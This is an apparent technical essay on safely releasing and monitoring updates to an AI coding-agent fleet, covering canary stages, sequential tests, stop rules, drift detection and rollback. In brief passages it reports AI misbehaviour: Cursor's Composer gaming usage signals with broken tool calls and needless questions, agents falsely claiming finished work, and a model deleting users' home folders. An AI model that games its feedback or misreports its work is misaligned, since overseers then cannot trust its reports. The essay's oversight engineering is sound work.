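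A system prompt is also easy to treat as a minor setting. Anthropic added the line about message length to Claude Code's prompt on April 16, 2026, and removed it on April 20. That change and the two other faults in Claude Code affected different parts of its traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised soak periods and gradual rollouts. The example company should also avoid overlapping rollouts, because they would make it hard to tell which update had caused a complaint.

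Some researchers would give small prompt edits a lighter process. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting updates by risk and gives a wording change as an example of low risk. The bank Nubank edits its customer-support agents' prompts one component at a time, and *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) says that changing one step doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. The Claude Code line is a counterexample, since it was only a wording change. An edit that can't give the agent new permissions can't cause some kinds of harm, but its length is a poor predictor of how far its effects will spread.

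Nubank puts model upgrades through the same process as prompt changes. When it moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model looked up customer information before answering only if the prompt explicitly told it to. Nubank added that instruction, and GPT-5 with the new prompt then did better with customers than GPT-4.1 with the old one.

### Seven stages for release 58

The example company could release its new model and prompt on the following schedule. The numbers are illustrative, and a company with a smaller fleet would need longer soak periods or larger shares.

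| Stage | What it can reveal | Soak period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 20,000 tasks | Commands the new version would run on today's tasks | 2 days | No new kind of dangerous command |
| Staff, 300 agents | Crashes, confusing messages, odd behavior | 2 days | An explanation for every crash and serious complaint |
| Volunteers, 500 agents | Trouble with unfamiliar machines and projects | 3 days | An explanation for every serious complaint |
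| 1%, 1,000 agents | Differences from release 57 among ordinary users | 8 days | No stop rule triggered, and a fall of 2 points in completed tasks ruled out |
| 10%, 10,000 agents | Rarer faults, and faults that affect only small groups | 2 days | The same, checked separately for each operating system and major programming language |
| 50%, 50,000 agents | Overloaded servers, and trouble between agents on shared projects | 2 days | No stop rule triggered, and enough server capacity for the whole fleet |
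| All 100,000 agents | Very rare faults and slow changes in how people use the agent | 14 days of close watching | No open serious report before the company retires release 57 |

The update would reach everyone after 19 days. OpenAI's GPT-4o update took two.

In shadow running, the new version works on live tasks alongside the old one, and the company records the new version's output but doesn't use it. Uber did this with a filter that blocks improper requests to its agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter ran on real traffic without enforcing its decisions, which let Uber find legitimate requests that the filter's rules did not yet cover.

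Shadow running is harder with a coding agent because two agents can't both edit the same files. The new version needs its own disposable copy of the project, with connections to outside services blocked or simulated. Once its edits differ from the old version's, the developer's later replies may not apply to its code. Shadow running can therefore show that an agent would have deleted a folder, but not whether a developer would have liked its work. Lonkar still recommends it for agents that can change records. As an alternative, he suggests an approval-gated mode, in which a person approves the new version's actions before they take effect.

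Staff have to use the exact release that customers will get. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's staff missed faults in Claude Code partly because they were using different builds from the public. Even with the right build, staff and volunteers are unusual users. They are good at describing problems, but a low failure rate among them doesn't show that ordinary customers will also see few failures.

Nubank's rollouts show that companies can test updates to real agents on a small percentage of traffic. Gupta and colleagues tested ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. They dropped unpromising variants after offline tests and started each of the others at 1% of traffic. At the 1–5% stage, Nubank watches satisfaction, errors, the share of customers who solve their problem without a human, and how often the agent hands customers over to human staff. It needs several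 measures because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing over all difficult customers.

There is little evidence about the best soak period. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a prompt change to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the example fleet, that would provide 100,000 to 400,000 tasks but expose at least 5,000 developers from the start. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) argues that companies should test the length of these periods and the limits for reversing an update instead of relying on custom.

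### Keeping the old version intact

A gradual release is much easier if the company never edits a version that is in use. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this for its guardrails, the filters that detect and block attacks on language models. Cisco's engineers cannot change a guardrail version once it exists, so they deploy a changed copy beside it, and a router sends each customer's requests to one version or the other.

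Cisco first runs a new detection model beside the current one outside production. Its analysts compare the two versions' decisions on a large collection of prompts and fix systematic errors. The new version then runs in shadow mode in production, and Cisco gradually moves customers to it. The process takes days to weeks. If something goes wrong, Cisco can immediately send customers back to the old version, which is still running unchanged.

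Copying also lets engineers install a new version in production before anyone relies on it. Running two versions costs more, though Cisco reduces the cost by reusing stored results for unchanged parts. The example company can do the same with its prompts, tools and server software, but it depends on its provider to keep the old model available.

The system is good evidence that a company can run this kind of release process, but Swanda and colleagues don't report how many faults it caught. A guardrail is also simpler than an agent. It gives the same answer to the same input and leaves nothing behind, whereas an agent may leave edited files and saved notes that the next version will read.

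### Choosing who gets the new version

The company should choose the 1% at random. If it picked customers who update eagerly, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the release or from the customers. The rollout service can hash each agent's ID together with the release number and convert the result to a number from 0 to 100. Agents with numbers below 1 get release 58 at the 1% stage, and those with numbers below 10 get it at the 10% stage, so no agent switches back and forth as the share grows. Because the hash includes the release number, the same developers aren't always first.

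An equal number of agents at the top of the range stay on release 57 as a control group. Comparing the canary with last week's results would be less reliable, because people's work changes from week to week. The first agents to switch tend to be on machines that restart every day, so to keep the groups comparable, the company should assign both in advance and start counting each agent's tasks after its next restart.

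A staged release could randomize individual tasks, sessions or users. Randomizing tasks gives the most precise comparison, but a developer might use both versions in one morning, and the new version would often continue work that the old one had started. Randomizing sessions reduces this problem. For a coding agent, randomizing users is usually best because each developer then has one consistent tool and can notice gradual changes. Netflix similarly randomizes devices in its canary tests, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

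The disadvantage is that one developer's tasks resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of tasks from different people. A standard formula adjusts for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per developer and r is the correlation between tasks from the same developer. In eight days, 1,000 agents do 160,000 tasks, or 160 each. If r is 0.05, the divisor is 8.95, and those tasks provide as much information as about 17,900 independent ones. If the company ignored this, it would treat chance differences as real.

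#### Finishing a task on one version

A task should normally finish on the version it began with. Halfway through, the agent's context contains plans and tool results from the old version. A new model may misread them, and a new prompt may refer to tools that the session doesn't have. If a task failed after switching versions, the company also couldn't tell which version caused the failure. The rollout service should switch the agent only between tasks. Sessions that stay open for weeks need a limit, perhaps 24 hours, after which the next task starts on the new version. If the old version turns out to be dangerous, the company should stop the task instead of switching versions in the middle.

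#### Agents that affect each other

Comparing two groups assumes that the version one agent runs doesn't affect another agent's results. Suppose two developers share a project, and one has release 58 while the other still has release 57. If the release 58 agent leaves the code in a mess, the release 57 agent may fail its next task because of it. Release 57 then looks worse than it is, and the comparison understates the harm from release 58. The new version might also run so many tests that it slows down a server both agents use.

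The company can avoid most of this by assigning everyone on a team or project to the same version, but it then has fewer independent groups to compare. If its 100,000 developers belong to 5,000 teams, the 1% stage contains only 50 teams, and a single unusual team can distort the result. Individual assignment is reasonable for developers who work alone.

Cloudflare runs independent copies of some of its services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. This keeps a fault away from the most critical customers. But free customers may use a product differently, so a good result among them is weaker evidence than one in a random group. Free customers also bear more of the risk.

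### How long a rare fault stays hidden

At the 1% stage, the canary does 20,000 tasks a day. If release 58 spoils one task in 10,000, the chance that it spoils none of n tasks is 0.9999ⁿ. The canary therefore has a 95% chance of spoiling at least one within about 30,000 tasks, or 1.5 days.

Someone also has to notice the fault. A developer may take weeks to notice a deleted file, or may assume that a colleague removed it. If people notice only one fault in five, they notice one per 50,000 tasks, and the company needs about 150,000 tasks, or 7.5 days. The 1% stage therefore has an eight-day soak period.

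A single report may not be enough to identify the cause. The company would need about 315,000 tasks for a 95% chance of at least three reports. That takes nearly 16 days at 1% but less than two at 10%, so it makes sense to move on once the 1% stage has ruled out frequent faults.

The fault spoils about two tasks a day at the 1% stage and 200 a day at full release. In either case, five tasks go wrong on average before someone first notices. This happens sooner at full release, where there is a 95% chance that someone notices the fault in less than two hours. Staging limits the damage done after that. If the company takes two days to trace the report to the update and stop it, the fault spoils another four tasks at 1%, compared with 400 at full release.

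These calculations assume that the fault can occur in any task. Suppose it affects only developers who use a particular database, and they make up one in 2,000 users. A random group of 1,000 has a 61% chance of including none of them, and a longer soak period wouldn't help because the same 1,000 people would still be using the agent. The 10% stage, with 10,000 agents, would almost certainly include some.

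### Checking the results every day

A company will want to check its results every day and stop the rollout as soon as they turn bad. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this, as it was before release, because each check is another opportunity for a bad result to appear by chance. Checking the accumulating data ten times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

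Netflix's developers fell into the habit of checking canary test results repeatedly as data came in. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, checking after every new pair of results up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test raised none.

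The company can also keep a running score during a rollout. Suppose the canary and the control group have 1,000 agents each, and the score starts at 1. Each time a developer reports a spoiled task, the company multiplies the score by 1.5 if the agent was running release 58, or by 0.5 if it was running release 57. If the versions are equally reliable, the next report is equally likely to come from either group, so the score stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it.

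If release 58 is worse, more of the reports come from its group and the score climbs. Eight reports in a row from that group are enough to push the score past 20, as are 16 of the first 20. The company should count only one report per developer, since a single frustrated person could otherwise stop a release. This method compares each group's share of the reports, an option Lindon and colleagues suggest when usage varies during the test.

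Sequential tests can detect common faults very quickly. In one of Netflix's canary tests, a bug kept some devices from playing videos, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the test took 65 seconds to detect that videos were slow to start. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. The new test also compares the whole distribution of results instead of only the average. This would be useful for agents too, because a new version could have the same average task time as the old one but occasionally get stuck for hours.

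However, a sequential test needs more data than a single-use test to detect a small difference. With 20,000 independent tasks, the method that Lindon and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points around a failure rate, compared with 1 point for the single-use version. Neither would detect a fault that occurs in one task out of 10,000. The running score would also be slow to detect it, because at the 1% stage people would notice only about two such faults in five days. Rare but serious faults therefore need a rule that doesn't depend on detecting a statistical difference.

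### Automatic stop rules

The company should set its stop rules before the rollout begins. The following limits are examples for the 1% stage.

| Signal from the release 58 group | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agent deletes files outside the project, sends out a password, or runs a command the user refused | 1 logged case |
| Harness crashes or fails to start | 20 agents in an hour, and more than twice as many as in the control group |
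| Agents stop sending reports | 5% fewer active agents than in the control group for an hour |
| Running scores for spoiled tasks, undone edits, failed tests, false claims of finished work, and complaints | Any score reaches 100 |
| Median cost of a task | 30% above the control group for a day |

Because there are five scores, the limit for each is 100 instead of 20. Each score then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the overall chance within 5%. At this limit, a score needs 12 reports in a row from release 58 to trigger a stop.

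Missing reports belong on the list because a crashed agent may be unable to report its own crash. A company that counted only error messages could therefore think a failing update was working. Netflix found its playback bug because fewer videos were starting successfully.

When a signal reaches its limit, the rollout service stops giving release 58 to more agents. If the signal is a logged case of serious harm, the service also pauses the agents that already have the release. Both steps should happen automatically, but only a person should be able to restart the rollout. Lonkar recommends also giving a named person the authority to stop a canary, since a worrying report may not match any automatic rule. He says the agent must not modify itself during the canary, because the company would then be watching a different version from the one it tested.

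Some of these stops will be false alarms. A single logged deletion might be something the developer asked for, and the rollout would pause for a few hours while someone checked. That delay matters little at the 1% stage. At the 50% stage, where the fleet does a million tasks a day on the new version, the company will need to adjust the limits for the larger group, or harmless events will stop every release. It can test the rules on records of earlier good and bad releases to see how often they would have been right.

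### When waiting is dangerous

When an update fixes something harmful, releasing it slowly lets the harm continue. Suppose release 57 leaks a password in one task out of 100,000, or 20 times a day across the fleet. If the fix took the full 19 days to roll out, the agents would leak about 350 more passwords than if it were released everywhere at once. A gradual release can also help attackers, who may work out the flaw from the fix while most of the fleet is still exposed.

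The quickest response is often to switch something off. If the leak comes from one tool, the company can disable that tool within minutes and take longer over the proper repair. Cisco also combines quick fixes with slower ones in its guardrails. When a new attack appears, Swanda and colleagues write a signature, a fixed rule that matches a pattern in text. Signatures have more predictable effects than a retrained model, so Cisco can release them quickly while the model goes through its longer process. Even so, Cisco checks each signature against its collection of past prompts, tries it in a staging environment and releases it to customers gradually.

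If the company has to change the agent itself, it should keep the stages and shorten them. It might allow one hour with staff, two hours at 1%, three at 10% and six at 50%. With tasks spread evenly over the day, the old version would leak about seven more passwords during those 12 hours.

The shorter path leaves less time to find faults in the fix. If the fix spoiled one task in 10,000 and people noticed one in five of the spoiled tasks, the chance of anyone noticing before half the fleet had the fix would be only 41%. By the end of the 12 hours, it would have spoiled about 28 tasks. That harm is probably worth accepting to prevent about 350 password leaks, but it would not be worth accepting to fix a minor annoyance. The emergency release should contain only the fix and should still require the usual two signatures, and the stop rules should stay on.

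Cloudflare's engineers staged the main emergency fix that led to its December 2025 outage, but they released a supporting change, which disabled the testing tool, everywhere at once. They followed the standard procedure for their emergency switch, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The example company should stage every change that accompanies an emergency fix, and test its off switches on each kind of tool before it needs them.

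People also need to be able to reach those switches. Cloudflare runs its internal tools on its own network, so an outage can lock engineers out of the systems they need to fix it. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services and, in April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff. A company whose engineers rely on its own coding agent could have the same problem if a bad update disabled the agent and they needed it to write the fix.

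Any team with a deadline will be tempted to misuse the emergency path, so the company can require someone outside the team to declare the emergency and name the harm that waiting would cause. Within three days of the release, the team then runs the tests it skipped. If the fix fails those tests, the company replaces it with a better one, released through the ordinary stages.

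## Watching for changes in behavior after release

Some faults get past every test and rollout stage, and the company learns of them only from agents already in use. Claude Code had three such faults in the spring of 2026. Almost seven weeks passed between the change that introduced the first and the release that removed the last.

### Three faults in Claude Code

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models |
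|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. A message inside the program explained why the default had changed. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default. Its tests had measured the small loss of quality, but they could not measure how much users would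 mind it.

The reasoning bug came from a change meant to make idle sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once after a session had been idle for over an hour, but it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. As the agent lost more of this record, it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits early.

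This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

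The length limits, added in response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic did not run a broader set of tests with individual lines removed until after the complaints. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops of that size are easy to miss without a very large number of runs.

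The faults were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. Two were live together from March 26 to April 7, and none were live between April 10 and April 16. A developer who had manually chosen high effort avoided the first fault but not the second. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

Some customers investigated on their own. An engineering director at the chipmaker AMD, whose team had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once, had Opus 4.6 analyze its own logs. VibeCodeHQ reports that these covered 234,760 tool calls from January to early April. According to Claw Times, the agent had gone from reading 6.6 files per edit to reading two. The director suspected an update that hid the model's reasoning from users, but Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this update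 changed only the display. Her measurements may be sound even if she was wrong about the cause. Her team's work had gone well until early February, so if the decline began that month, Anthropic's three changes can't explain all of it.

By late April, Fortune (2026) was reporting that several users had canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic promised to use soak periods and gradual rollouts, test every prompt change on each model separately, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model. It also said more staff would use the public build, and it began giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on the faulty change with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

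Nearly all of these remedies apply before or during a release. Anthropic says it discovered the faults through users who sent feedback or posted examples it could reproduce.

### A habit that grew over several versions

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models gradually mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors, with no sudden change to investigate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this very alarming, because a single mention in one answer does no harm.

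Mentions of goblins and other creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, a training reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style had favored answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them.

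OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers given with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which strengthened the habit further.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the Codex instructions to suppress mentions of the creatures and published a command for users who wanted to restore them.

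A staged rollout can easily miss this kind of drift because it compares each release only with the previous one. If a habit grows by 20% per release, each increase may look tolerable, but after five releases the habit is about two and a half times as common. The example company should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as a release from a year ago. It can count every word and every type of tool call and list the ones whose frequency has changed most, so that finding a habit doesn't depend on a researcher happening to look for it.

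### Signals from the fleet

The harness's logs make an agent easier to monitor than a chatbot, but none of the signals below measures quality directly. The delays are rough estimates for the example fleet.

| Signal | Delay | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | Minutes | Rises when tasks get harder as well as when the agent gets worse |
| Files read before an edit | Minutes | Falls harmlessly if the agent already has the files in its context |
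| Retries, where the developer repeats or rewords a request | Minutes to hours | Misses people who give up, and counts people who change their minds |
| Undone work | Days to weeks | Counts code that developers replaced for other reasons, and misses bad code that nobody has checked |
| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Come from a vocal minority, and increase after news coverage |
| Graded samples of finished tasks | About a day | Miss whatever the grader overlooks, and customers who don't share their data |

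The signals available soonest after a release describe what the agent did, and it takes longer to get a sense of whether it helped. The maker of the code editor Zed publishes weekly counts of agent activity but warns that they don't measure quality, because a shorter session might produce better code. A sudden drop in the number of files an agent reads before an edit is therefore best treated as a reason to look at some transcripts. The coding tool Cursor tracked a measure closer to usefulness, its "Keep Rate", which is the fraction of the agent's code still in the user's project after fixed intervals. Longer intervals give a better measure but delay the result.

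User ratings are informative but scarce. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a way to get more precise results from the same number of ratings, tested with more than 15,000 users of the open-source coding agent OpenHands. The researchers trained a model to predict user satisfaction, then combined its predictions with the real ratings. This made the margins of error 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test, which would have needed about 2.8 times as many ratings to match them. However, the predictions can't correct for bias in the ratings themselves, such as the high ratings users gave the sycophantic GPT-4o.

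Graded samples let the company choose which tasks to look at. Suppose it grades 2,000 of the fleet's 2 million daily tasks and finds that agents falsely claimed to have finished the work in 1% of them, or about 20 a day. If that number doubled, the company would probably notice the next day. To distinguish a rise to 24 a day from chance, it would need samples from about 11 days before the change and 11 days after. Graders should rely mainly on the logged actions, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that reading models' reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee them.

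Rare, serious faults hardly change these averages. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without its usual protections. The model would try to create a temporary home folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then delete the real one by mistake. A few complaints were enough to uncover this, which is a good reason for a person to read every report of lost data.

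Like test scores, signals from deployed agents become less useful once the company trains on them. Cursor retrained its Composer model on signals from real use and shipped a new version every five hours. The agent's code lasted longer, and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But according to a summary on daily.dev, the model also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

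### Tracing a fault through the release manifest

When a signal changes, the company has to find out which component is responsible. For example, developers might start undoing more of the agent's edits while release 58 is rolling out. If every task's log includes the hash of the release manifest, the company can group tasks by version and look for groups whose manifests differ in only one entry.

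| Model | Prompt | Harness | Edits undone within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 7.2 | 6.0% |
| Old | 40 | 7.3 | 6.1% |
| New | 41 | 7.3 | 8.1% |

The top two rows differ only in the harness and have almost the same rate, so harness 7.3 is probably not the cause by itself. The model and the prompt changed together, and the manifest allows no combination that would separate their effects. The company therefore has to test them offline, by repeating the ablation of prompt 41's six new lines on some of the affected tasks. If no line makes a difference, the model is the more likely cause.

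Machines still on harness 7.2 are the ones people rarely restart, so they may not be comparable to machines that have updated. Comparing each developer's results before and after the update removes much of this bias.

Logs should record the settings the agent actually used, which may differ from the defaults. When a user complained that Claude Code was making things up, Cherny (bcherny) read five transcripts and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. The agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This suggested that the cause was a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn.

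Similar groupings would have helped separate the three Claude Code faults. The effort change affected only people on the default setting, the reasoning bug only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and the length limits only sessions with the new prompt. These groupings are easy to see afterward, but in March somebody would have had to think of grouping sessions by idle time.

A company that uses another firm's agent may not have the information to tell which component caused a change in behavior. Zed's *Agent Metrics* breaks down results by model only for Zed's own agent, because outside agents such as Codex don't reliably report which model they are using. A lower overall score also doesn't show what the agent is doing wrong, so Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends narrow tests of single behaviors, such as whether the agent runs the tests before submitting its work.

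A decline in an agent's performance doesn't always have a single cause. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that Codex was steadily getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large fault that would explain the decline. The team attributed it to several small faults, together with gradual shifts in behavior that features such as compaction had encouraged.

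### Changes the provider doesn't announce

If quality falls and no entry in the manifest has changed, the cause may be a remote tool, the agent's saved notes, a change in developers' work or the hosted model, which an operator can't inspect directly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine model providers they examined offer versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one described in its safety tests. DeepSeek put out ten documented releases in 19 months under the alias *deepseek-chat*.

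The best-known evidence that such changes matter is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's drop on primes is partly explained by how it responded to the prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version usually ignored the request and answered yes or no.

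AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that these results showed a change in behavior, not the loss of ability that many people took them to prove. The June version added text around its code, which stopped the code from running as pasted but didn't make it wrong. The original prime test had also used only prime numbers. In the article's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the calculation.

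The objection is strong on the code and weaker on the primes. Chen and colleagues later tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and the figures above, from that larger test, still show the drop. The two results don't contradict each other, because the critics had deliberately chosen composites without small factors, which are harder to recognize as composite. The dispute hardly matters to an operator because, as the critics themselves point out, a program that expects clean code fails either way. The study doesn't show that a pinned model changed without notice, since it compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labeled as different.

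### Tracking log probabilities

Rerunning a large set of questions every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send only the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these logarithms.

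The numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers handle requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines. The test therefore compares two sets of replies, perhaps ten from last week and ten from today:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) ÷ k

Here a₁ is the average log probability of the first token in the old replies, b₁ is its average in the new ones, and k is the number of different tokens that appear. If a token is missing from a reply, the researchers give it the lowest value in that reply. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 last week, and average −0.56, −1.28 and −2.10 today. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0, so S is 0.06.

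A permutation test checks whether an S of 0.06 is larger than chance would usually produce. The software pools all 20 replies and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, recomputing S each time. If only four of 1,000 splits give an S of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the difference between last week and today is probably real.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. It could detect a single step of further training on one example, though it was less able to detect changes made with LoRA, a kind of training that changes the weights much less. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a slightly less accurate method based on exam questions.

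The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint was one model served by one company. They replaced the p-value with a stricter alarm, which compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier alarms, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

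The main limitation is that most services don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also interfere with the checks, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and send it to the old model.

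An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether the agent got worse. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares the text of 800 short replies at a time. When it raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The operator should run its regression set after an alarm.

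### Services that reveal no probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only its replies. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations on the server decide which one the model returns. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which it returns the same token every time.

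The software finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. For each later check, it collects only three replies per input and measures how far they differ from the reference.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company replaced an older Mistral model with a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

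The trial covered only inexpensive models, so it shows little about the models most coding agents use. The method also needs a very low temperature, so it may not work with models that accept no custom temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. After a real change, the operator may have to look for new border inputs, because the old ones no longer produce ties.

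### Gates on the operator's side

An operator needs to know whether a change affects its own product. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that operators write down what they require of a model and test those requirements themselves. In the paper's example, more than 95% of a coding assistant's database programs must pass their tests, all of its structured data must be in the correct format, and none of its code may fail a security check. Each category must pass separately, so better database code can't make up for a security flaw.

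In one test, seven Claude models were given 25 prompts, each run three to five times. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable from model to model, but structured data was not. One model returned an empty result because of security concerns, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and a third wrapped its answers in information nobody had asked for. Any of these failures might break a program that reads the output.

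Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it was very small. They ran the prompts by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show a fixed model version. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test and failed a safety check the next day. They suggest an unannounced change in infrastructure caused this, but it could equally have been chance. They chose their pass marks by intuition and say that nobody yet knows how to set them well.

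Operators should also read their contracts before they automate such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough that they might cover it. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright. These restrictions are probably not aimed at operators checking their own products, but written permission would confirm that the tests are allowed.

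A gate can stop an operator from moving to a new pinned version, but when the provider changes the model behind an existing name, the fleet is already using the changed model by the time the test fails. The operator can then adjust its prompt, switch to a backup model it has already tested, or pause the affected tasks.

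## Rolling an update back

When an update causes problems, the company has to decide how much of it to undo and how quickly. In many past incidents, finding the fault took longer than removing it. The times in this table are measured from when each change went live.

| Incident | Company noticed | First remedy | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty file, July 2024 | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
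| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 3 days | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Within hours | A few hours | A few hours |
| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | The next morning | 16 hours (bot disabled) | Not published |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Within a day | 1 to 3 days | 5 days, for paying users only |
| Cloudflare's outage, December 2025 | Within minutes | About 25 minutes | About 25 minutes |
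| Claude Code's lower effort setting, March 2026 | Not published | Not published | 34 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning bug, March 2026 | Not published | 15 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Within 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |

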